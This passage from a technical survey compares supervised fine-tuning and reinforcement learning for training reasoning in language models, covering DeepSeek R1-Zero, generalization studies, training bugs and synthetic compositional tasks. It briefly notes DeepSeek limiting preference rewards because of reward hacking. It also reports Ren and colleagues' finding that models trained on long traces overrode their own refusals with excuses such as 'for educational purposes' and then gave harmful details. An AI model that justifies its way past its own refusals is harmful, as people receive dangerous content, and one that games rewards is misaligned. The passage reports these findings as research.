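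### Filtered imitation and the policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues describe their method as an approximation to RL. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, wrong attempts drop out of the policy gradient. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $p$, its average reward on that problem is also $p$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}(y \text{ correct})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = p \;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big]$$

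The last average is the direction in which SFT on the model's own correct solutions would move the model. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives STaR's loss as the ordinary SFT loss on the filtered samples. So on a single problem, filtered imitation and the policy gradient point in the same direction and differ only by the factor $p$.

When training covers many problems, that factor affects how much weight each one gets. Other things being equal, the policy gradient gives a problem that the model solves half the time 50 times the weight of one that it solves 1% of the time. Keeping the same number of correct solutions for every problem removes the factor. The update then raises $\log p$, because $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

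The match holds only at the moment of sampling. After an update, the model would write somewhat different solutions, and the formula requires new samples. STaR makes many updates on the old set before sampling again, and it takes only the model's most likely solution to each problem. RL usually samples again much sooner. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek drew 8,192 new attempts after every 16 updates, so the training text continued to reflect the model's current abilities and mistakes.

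RL also pushes the model away from failed attempts, by subtracting a baseline from the reward. On average this doesn't change the update, but it matters when the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose four attempts at 4 + 3 × 5 are all correct, and by chance three begin with 3 and one with 4. Filtered imitation would make the model more likely to begin with 3, so the next samples would tend to begin with 3 more often. With a baseline, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. A model trained by filtered imitation can therefore lose variety through chance alone, and this can build up over many rounds.

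### RL without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any selected examples of reasoning, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, so it didn't have to discover that writing steps was useful. Its only other guidance came from rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. Training took 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

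*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses also became much longer, and both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. One solution broke off partway through, described an "aha moment", and started the problem again.

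DeepSeek still used demonstrations for the final R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. Its training had also covered only tasks with checkable answers, which left it weak at writing and general questions. The scores at each stage show what the demonstrations changed:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Codeforces rating (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
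|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, RL only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 | 46.6% |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after its first RL stage | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 | 72.0% |
| R1 after SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 | 78.1% |
| R1 after its second RL stage | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 | 83.3% |

R1-Zero was about as good as the final R1 on AIME and better on the Chinese olympiad. The demonstrations mostly made the model easier to use. But training on a few thousand traces was enough to reach 59.0% on AIME, so imitation produced much of the same improvement with far less training, provided that someone already had suitable traces.

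R1-Zero is strong evidence that rewards for final answers can turn a good base model into a good reasoner, but weaker evidence about where the reasoning came from. DeepSeek trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on web pages and e-books, and notes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says that the mathematics and code in this data exposed the model to a large amount of worked reasoning.

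Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition problems. Before any RL, the model wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", and proposed rechecking the problem's conditions. Nearly all the other base models they tested did this too. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its responses with such passages weren't reliably more accurate than those without. Counting words like "wait" is also a crude measure of self-correction. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a replication of R1's training in which the model learned complex self-correction without using such human-sounding phrases.

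RL therefore didn't invent reflection. It made reflection more common and may have made it better timed, which a count of words can't show.

R1-Zero's responses may also have grown longer partly because GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. In a wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 if the attempt has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. The model can thus reduce the penalty on each token by writing longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues designed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this division. With it, wrong answers no longer grew steadily longer, and accuracy did not suffer. However, R1-Zero's accuracy jumped after DeepSeek raised the length limit, which suggests that some of the extra text was useful.

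Liu and colleagues also found that a base model's starting score can depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five sets of problems when given only the question, 26.5% with its own chat format and 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt. When an RL experiment starts with an unsuitable prompt, some of the gain only restores what the model could already do.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

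High scores on problems like those in training don't show what a model has learned, so several groups have tested SFT and RL on altered or unrelated tasks. The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In its card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as the prompt explained. In its navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative directions such as "slightly left". Both tasks had text and image versions. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested the model on cards of a different colour and in a different city.

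They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B until it could do the task, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation:

| What changed in the test | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
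| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT made the model worse in every row and RL made it better. RL's gains on new card values were small, though, and depended on verbal feedback from a checker after each attempt, which the model could use to try again. RL raised accuracy on these values by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 with one. RL also depended on the SFT that preceded it. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, its output rambled and it never learned the card game. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL couldn't restore the model's ability to follow new rules.

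Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics improves performance on other tasks. Among more than 20 open reasoning models, those trained with RL transferred their gains more consistently than those trained with SFT. Because these models differ in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with each method on the same mathematics problems. The SFT run used correct traces from the larger Qwen3-32B, while the RL run, which used GRPO, relied only on the answers.

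| Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The methods score similarly on the first three tests. They differ greatly on programming and on tasks that need little reasoning, where SFT damaged abilities the base model already had. HaluEval consists mostly of yes-or-no questions, so a score of 2.3% probably means the model had stopped answering in a form the scorer accepted, which is a real failure but not a loss of knowledge.

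A plausible cause is that RL trains on text the model already tends to write, while SFT pushes it toward another model's wording at every token. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's token probabilities much less. The change in its internal activity fits this explanation less well. On mathematics, this change was 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT, but on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, it was 36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT.

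Gains from RL on other kinds of problem can also transfer to new tasks. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained four models to find the best explanation for incomplete evidence. GRPO with rewards for right answers alone raised scores on 11 tasks outside the training set by an average of about 4.7 points.

### Longer training, long traces and varied prompts

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced the weak transfer from SFT and then kept training. They used the same base model as Huan and colleagues and about 20,000 correct mathematics traces from the same teacher. After one pass through the traces, mathematics had improved a lot but instruction following had got worse. Over eight passes, scores outside mathematics fell and then rose above the base model's. The model's responses first grew very long, as it kept exploring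 unproductive paths, and later became shorter while it solved more problems.

The result also depended on what the model imitated:

| Training text for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same traces, final solution only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
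| Human solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long traces of the Countdown number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The Countdown row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that SFT only memorizes. The only mathematics in those traces is simple arithmetic, yet training on them improved the model on competition problems, programming and science. The model seems to have learned a way of searching and checking that it could use on other tasks. Training on the human solutions, which were short and often skipped steps, made it worse at nearly everything. Anyone who had tested only such data would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalize.

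Repeating traces helped more than adding different ones. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 traces gave 61.7% on AIME, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. Model size also mattered. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long.

After training on long traces, the models also complied with harmful requests much more often than before, and far more often than after training on the final solutions alone. They would begin with a warning, give a reason to continue (for example, "for educational purposes") and then provide the harmful details. Such self-justification appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on final solutions and 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest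 that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter base model and using the same problems, batch size, length limit and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, including the ones outside mathematics, while the results on general abilities were mixed. This reverses Huan and colleagues' result, but they don't take it as proof that SFT is better, because the two runs used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward and its outputs can lose variety early in training.

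Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to Chu and colleagues' card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. After SFT, success fell to zero. But when Lin and colleagues gave the new instructions and scored answers by the old words, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzle, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. This may also explain why Chu and colleagues' model fell to 1.3% when the direction words changed.

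The remedy was to vary that part. Lin and colleagues used random words for the moves in each training example and several values for the face cards, always stated in the prompt. They also tried adding worked steps to the training examples. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, moves as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 | Cards, five instead of four |
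|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT with worked steps | 80% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT with worked steps, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 69% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to follow new instructions, and worked steps helped it with harder problems. SFT with both beat RL in every column. But the worked steps came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT distilled what another model had learned through RL. The RL baseline also looks weak. In Sokoban, the model was rewarded for matching an expert's move, and a Llama model trained this way solved only 43% of the puzzles even in their original form. In the five-card game, the same Llama model did better with RL (37%) than with the best SFT data (23%).

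*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also seeks an explanation in the data, for models that process images, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. Together, these results make "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" a poor general rule. It fits SFT on short answers with a fixed prompt well, and perhaps brief SFT on long traces, but not SFT that trains a capable model for long enough on good, varied traces.

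### The order of SFT and RL, and two software bugs

Most developers use SFT first and RL second. Starting in 2025, several papers reported that combining them in one stage worked better, for example by adding a stronger model's traces to the group of attempts in GRPO. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these papers had compared their methods with a faulty version of SFT.

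To save memory, training software splits each batch into pieces, computes a gradient for each piece and adds them up before it updates the model. Starting in September 2024, a bug in the widely used library DeepSpeed caused it, in one common configuration, to pass on only the first piece's gradient and silently drop the rest. A second bug, in OpenRLHF and some other programs, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 tokens to learn from and another has 10,000, each token in the shorter piece counts 100 times as much. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%, and the DeepSpeed bug accounted for most of the difference.

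Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected two-stage method with five combined ones:

| Average on mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Best of five combined methods | 53.2% | 21.5% |

The combined methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so it affected only the baseline they were compared with. The paper on the best combined method for Qwen had a different problem, because it trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. That alone can lower the baseline's score about as much as the bugs. That method still led on science and general knowledge, with 62.5% against 59.9% for SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm the SFT settings behind two of the five methods, and the best Llama score for a combined method comes from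 its original paper, which used a simpler prompt. A combined stage might also help after proper SFT, which none of these papers had tried.

The results on Llama show most clearly why the order matters. Llama's pretraining included much less mathematics than Qwen's. After SFT, it solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of RL, so most groups of attempts contained something to learn from. The two combined methods that Limozin and colleagues reran on Llama started near zero and never passed 30%. SFT supplied the successful attempts that RL needs, much as worked examples in the prompt did for STaR.

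After SFT, Qwen scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, which is about what guessing would give. RL on mathematics alone then raised its score to 40.6%. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that RL does less damage than SFT outside the training subject, and suggests that RL can even repair some of that damage. RL also shortened Qwen's responses from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700. R1-Zero's responses grew during RL, so RL's effect on length depends partly on where the model starts. Most of the improvement in mathematics came quickly. With a higher learning rate, 50 updates instead of 500 were enough to reach 55.6%.

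For R1, DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning (RL). It saved the least reliable reward, from learned models of human preference, for the final 400 of the 1,700 updates in the second RL stage, because longer training on it risked reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that such rewards can work only after the earlier stages have made the reasoning solid.

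### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The disagreements above come partly from comparisons that differ in more than the training method:

| Comparison | What SFT imitated | Where RL started | What the two methods shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Text without long chains of thought, fixed rules | A model after SFT | Starting point, computation |
| Huan and colleagues | Traces from Qwen3-32B | The base model | Starting point, problems |
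| Ren and colleagues | Traces from Qwen3-32B | The base model | Starting point, problems, number of updates |
| Lin and colleagues | Traces from an RL-trained Qwen3-8B | A model after ten steps of SFT | Underlying model, tasks |

The methods differ most in the information they provide. Imitating Qwen3-32B gives a model thousands of tokens of a stronger model's reasoning on every problem, while GRPO only gives it a signal of whether each answer was right. If the model trained by imitation performs better, the stronger model's reasoning may be the cause.

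Computation is also hard to equalise. With 16 attempts per problem, RL generates and trains on 16 solutions, while SFT trains on one that already exists. For the same number of updates, RL therefore uses much more computation, unless one also counts the computation used to train the teacher and write the traces, which almost nobody does. Both methods also need suitable settings, equally varied prompts, a test format that the base model can handle, and scores from several points in training, since a single early test could fall in the dip that Ren and colleagues found. Limozin and colleagues recommend repeating important results with independently written software, which is how they noticed the bugs.

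Researchers could isolate credit assignment by comparing rejection fine-tuning with RL, without a teacher. Both methods would start from the same model, sample their own attempts at the same problems equally often, and use the same checker, so they would differ only in how they use failed attempts. This comparison is easiest on small artificial tasks, where researchers also know exactly what the model saw before this training began.

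## Small tasks whose training data is fully known

Nobody can list everything in a large model's pretraining data. When RL gets such a model to solve a problem it used to fail, the method may be new to the model, or it may come from a forum answer in that data that the model rarely imitated. Searching the data wouldn't settle this, because the same method can be worded in many ways. To show that RL taught a new skill, researchers need a task for which they know what the model had learned beforehand.

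Researchers can invent material that appears in no existing text and teach it to an existing model, or they can train a small model from scratch on text they generated themselves. The first method lets them use a realistic language model, but they know everything the model has seen only if they train it from scratch.

### Invented string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. The operations are ordinary, such as removing vowels or reversing the string, but the functions have meaningless names like func_16, so a model can't guess from the name what a function does.

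Their training had two stages. In the first, they showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function at a time and kept its correct solutions. They then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the code deleted from the prompts, so the model had to memorise what each function name stood for. In the second stage, the prompts contained only names, sometimes nested, as in func_2(func_16(x)). They trained some copies of the model with RL and one with repeated rounds of rejection fine-tuning. The test problems used functions that didn't appear in the second stage, nested up to eight deep.

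One test problem is to compute func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). First func_2 removes the vowels, giving "htk", then func_14 doubles every letter, giving "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates lower and upper case, giving "hHtTkK". After the first stage alone, the model answered "hToEk". It had treated func_14 as the function that alternates case, applied that to the original word and stopped. After RL on single functions, it answered "hTk", leaving out the doubling. After RL on pairs, it answered correctly, though after removing the vowels it mistakenly doubled the letters of the original word before doubling those of "htk".

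RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper combinations. RL that included pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at depth three and from 1% to about 15% at depth four, although training never combined more than two functions. Rejection fine-tuning on pairs raised accuracy at depth three by less than one percentage point.

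A model that got each function right 90% of the time and always combined them correctly would solve about 73% of depth-three problems, so 30% is far from mastery. But the types of mistakes changed. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers. Before RL on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were in applying a single function.

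RL also did more than reduce the number of attempts the model needed. At depth five, the RL-trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one attempt per problem to about 25 points with 1,024. On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as others have reported on standard benchmarks.

It is less clear that combining functions was new to the model. Llama's pretraining data surely included plenty of code with nested calls. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each applied just one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on pairs of functions could have partly undone that habit. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would help show whether RL restored an old skill or taught a new one.

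Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the skill carried over to Countdown, the number game in which the model might have to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). No model received RL on Countdown itself:

| Fine-tuned on simple Countdown problems | RL on strings | Countdown with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | about 35% |
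| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |

Practice at nesting string functions doubled a model's score on an arithmetic game, but only if the model had already learned the game's basic moves. When the game used four numbers, the best model's score fell to about 6%. The skill that transferred may be fairly general, such as continuing until every part of the problem is done.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

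Rejection fine-tuning may have failed on the string task partly because some functions often do nothing. For example, reversing the order of words and deleting everything that isn't a letter both leave a word like "htoek" unchanged. A model that ignores these functions can still get the right answer, and rejection fine-tuning then trains it to ignore them. A later study, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), removed functions that duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged, and kept only problems in which every function affects the final answer.

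Measuring how often a model succeeds through bad steps requires a task in which each step can be checked. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built such a task and trained a 12-layer transformer on it from scratch. (The ICML 2026 abstract is titled *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*.) The task uses 20 letters and a set of rules that expand a letter into a longer string. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. No two rules produce the same string, so every expansion can be reversed by a contraction. In pretraining, the model read chains of random expansions and contractions, with one rule applied per step.

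The researchers then gave the model an expanded string and rewarded it for contracting the string back to the original letter. For example, the model can contract ndiq to qiq, then to qs, then to a. The reward required the right final letter and a readable chain of steps, but it didn't check whether the steps followed the rules. The model could write at most 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit only on the easiest problems, and is too long by one or more steps on the rest.

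Here is how many of the 16 problems at each difficulty the pretrained model solved at least once:

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After RL, the model solved problems even at difficulties 4 and 5 with only 16 attempts per problem. Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first, then levelled off while RL continued to improve.

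The RL-trained model had learned shortcuts that were absent from its pretraining data. Some combined consecutive steps, such as going straight from qiq to a. Others applied separate rules at once, such as going from ndiq to qs. Early in RL, most successful solutions used one rule at a time. Shortcuts that combined consecutive steps became common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500 updates. Shortcuts that applied separate rules at once came later. The model also reused its shortcuts, so they weren't isolated lucky guesses.

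Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts too, but a large share of them matched no combination of rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all the attempts that contain the step gives

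$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If two of four attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. When an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the advantages of those three attempts add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two successes, one of which contains the shortcut.

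This comparison nearly isolates credit assignment, because the two methods differed mainly in how they handled failures. Learning from failures helped the model distinguish useful steps from steps that just happened to appear in a successful attempt.

But most of these problems were hard because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved more of them one rule at a time. RL found shorter methods because only short ones could earn a reward. That is different from solving problems that the known steps cannot solve.

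### What the model must already know

Whether the model reliably learned shortcuts during RL depended on how Abdulsalam and colleagues had arranged contractions in the pretraining text. It learned shortcuts early in RL when contractions often followed one another, but never learned them reliably when contractions were rarer and more scattered. In a control, the researchers kept the overall share of contractions high but put fewer of them in a row, and the model did about as badly as it had with the scattered text. The model had never seen a shortcut in pretraining, but it needed to have seen short runs of contractions.

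Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the need for prior skills more directly in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, using biographies of invented people. The model had to remember some facts about these people from its training text, while others appeared only in the prompt. In one example, the model has to give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, Amina Khan, and the model has to remember who Khan's business partner is.

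Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions that need only memory or only the prompt, on questions that combine the two, or on both kinds of question. They tested it on combined questions with familiar sequences of relations (such as business partner, then occupation), with new sequences of familiar relations, and with relations that no training question had used.

| Training | Familiar sequences | New sequences | New relations |
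|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on single skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| SFT on single skills, then RL on single skills | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| SFT on single skills, then RL on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| SFT on combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| SFT on single skills and combined questions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

RL on combined questions worked well only when the model had learned both single skills first. When Cheng and colleagues left out either skill, the model gained far less. They also trained models on a small number of combined questions instead of the single skills. These models started RL with similar scores but hardly improved, so the starting score doesn't explain the difference.

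The ranking in the table also depends on the test, with SFT on combined questions scoring best on familiar sequences and worst on new relations. Over three repeated runs, models that started from single skills before RL on combined questions scored 49% on new relations, compared with 32% for models that started from combined questions before the same RL. The two groups did not clearly differ on new sequences of familiar relations (66% and 67%).

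Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that SFT memorises patterns and RL is what combines skills looks too strong given the last row of the table. SFT on a mixture of all three kinds of question reached 43% on new relations without RL, so much of SFT's weakness in this experiment came from leaving the single skills out of its training data. RL still did better, by about 8 points.

### Practising skills separately

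Even if a model has to learn single skills first, mastering them was not enough to make it combine them unprompted in three studies. Yuan and colleagues found this after RL on single functions, and Cheng and colleagues found it after RL on single skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organise information.

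In a single-skill problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem adds further operations, such as deleting position 0 to get [2, 4, 3] and then inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on one kind of problem or the other. Training on single operations improved the model's performance on them but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. Two other models showed the same asymmetry when insertions alternated with deletions.

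The gap was largest when a problem split into branches whose results had to be merged. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but the one trained only on single steps scored close to zero on longer problems. The model trained on whole problems did much better, though its score also fell sharply as the problems got longer.

He and colleagues explain part of this with a bound on the chance of getting a combined problem wrong:

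$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, and $C_T$ measures how much more often a given situation comes up over the $T$ steps of a combined problem than in single-operation training. With 20 steps and an error rate of 0.5%, the bound is 10% if the situations are equally common in both. If some situation is ten times as common in combined problems, the bound can reach 100%, which is uninformative. Merging branches creates situations that never occur in single-operation training, so even perfect accuracy there doesn't guarantee success on combined problems. Conversely, if a mistake in the first operation ruins the answer, a model that usually solves whole sequences must usually get that operation right.

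He and colleagues also compared RL with SFT on step-by-step solutions written by a program. SFT did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, while RL generalised better to the larger problems. The solutions all followed a fixed template, and SFT on such uniform data has generalised badly in other experiments. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* offers a formal account of the difference, in which traces consist of reusable parts that RL is better at recombining in unfamiliar ways.

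In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure to combine skills. Its problems come from templates, so the researchers could train a model with RL on two skills and hold back every problem that needs both. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the model failed on the problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data, which contained no problems that rewarded combining skills.

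That can't be the whole explanation, because in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) skills did combine without any combined examples in training. Models wrote programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container. They trained on rotating containers and rotating objects separately and were tested on scenes where both rotate. The skills may have combined because a program can handle the two rotations in largely separate pieces of code, so the model mostly has to include both pieces. In a nested function or a multi-step calculation, by contrast, the model has to carry the result of one operation into the next, and a mistake there makes every later step wrong.

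Even practice on combined problems can fail if the model never succeeds at them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts led to large gains when the SFT data included some two-part chains, but to no gains when it included no chains, although the model could solve the parts. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Problem length may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, some of which it could probably already solve, whereas a model that starts with chains of three to five parts may never receive a reward to learn from. This is also the reason for including easy problems in the proofs about short problems.

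### The order in which combinations appear

Combinations of the same size aren't equally easy to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked which Countdown solutions a model mastered during RL. They drew each solution as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. The expression (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) is balanced because it multiplies two parts that each contain two numbers. The expressions ((8 − 2) × 3) + 1 and 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)) also use four numbers, but each is a chain of three dependent operations, the first leaning left and the second right.

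The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Among trees of the same depth, it had lasting trouble with those that lean to the right, perhaps partly because of reading order. The model can work out each result of a left-leaning expression as it writes, but in a right-leaning one that starts with "8 − (", it has to commit to subtracting something from 8 before it has worked out what.

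After RL, the model could also solve problems with more numbers than it had trained on and with tree shapes it hadn't seen. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reuses solutions to smaller parts. Studies that measure only the length of a problem would miss the differences between shapes, since the three expressions above are equally hard by that measure.

### Problems that need a different operation

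Transfer is weakest when a problem needs an operation that the training problems didn't involve. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this when they repeated their experiment with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through operations such as AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They replaced the operation names with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model to simplify one operation at a time. They then used RL to reward correct final answers within 128 tokens.

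The model after SFT solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit one operation at a time, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used valid shortcuts. To find out how general the shortcuts were, the researchers counted how often the model used each one correctly on new circuits where it applied:

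| Shortcut | Needed during RL | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three, the part in brackets is always false or always true, whatever Y is, so the model can drop it. The model extended this idea to a case it had never needed. In the last, the part in brackets can be true or false, and the shortcut depends on noticing that its value never changes the result. The model never used that shortcut.

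*OMEGA* found the same limit, with accuracy staying near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. Sun and colleagues also found it in the bouncing-ball task, where models trained on ordinary motion did poorly on qualitatively different cases, such as starting positions that make the ball repeat the same path forever.

These are failures to transfer to problems the model hadn't practised. Practising on such problems can work much better, as Sun and colleagues showed with puzzles based on *Manufactoria*. In this 2010 game, machines sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the machines, so its syntax can't have appeared in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept tapes that contain a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none,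 which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000.

The model learned nothing from RL that rewarded only complete solutions, because every attempt earned zero. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed let the model improve, but progress stalled after about 100 updates, with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly until the model solved the whole family.

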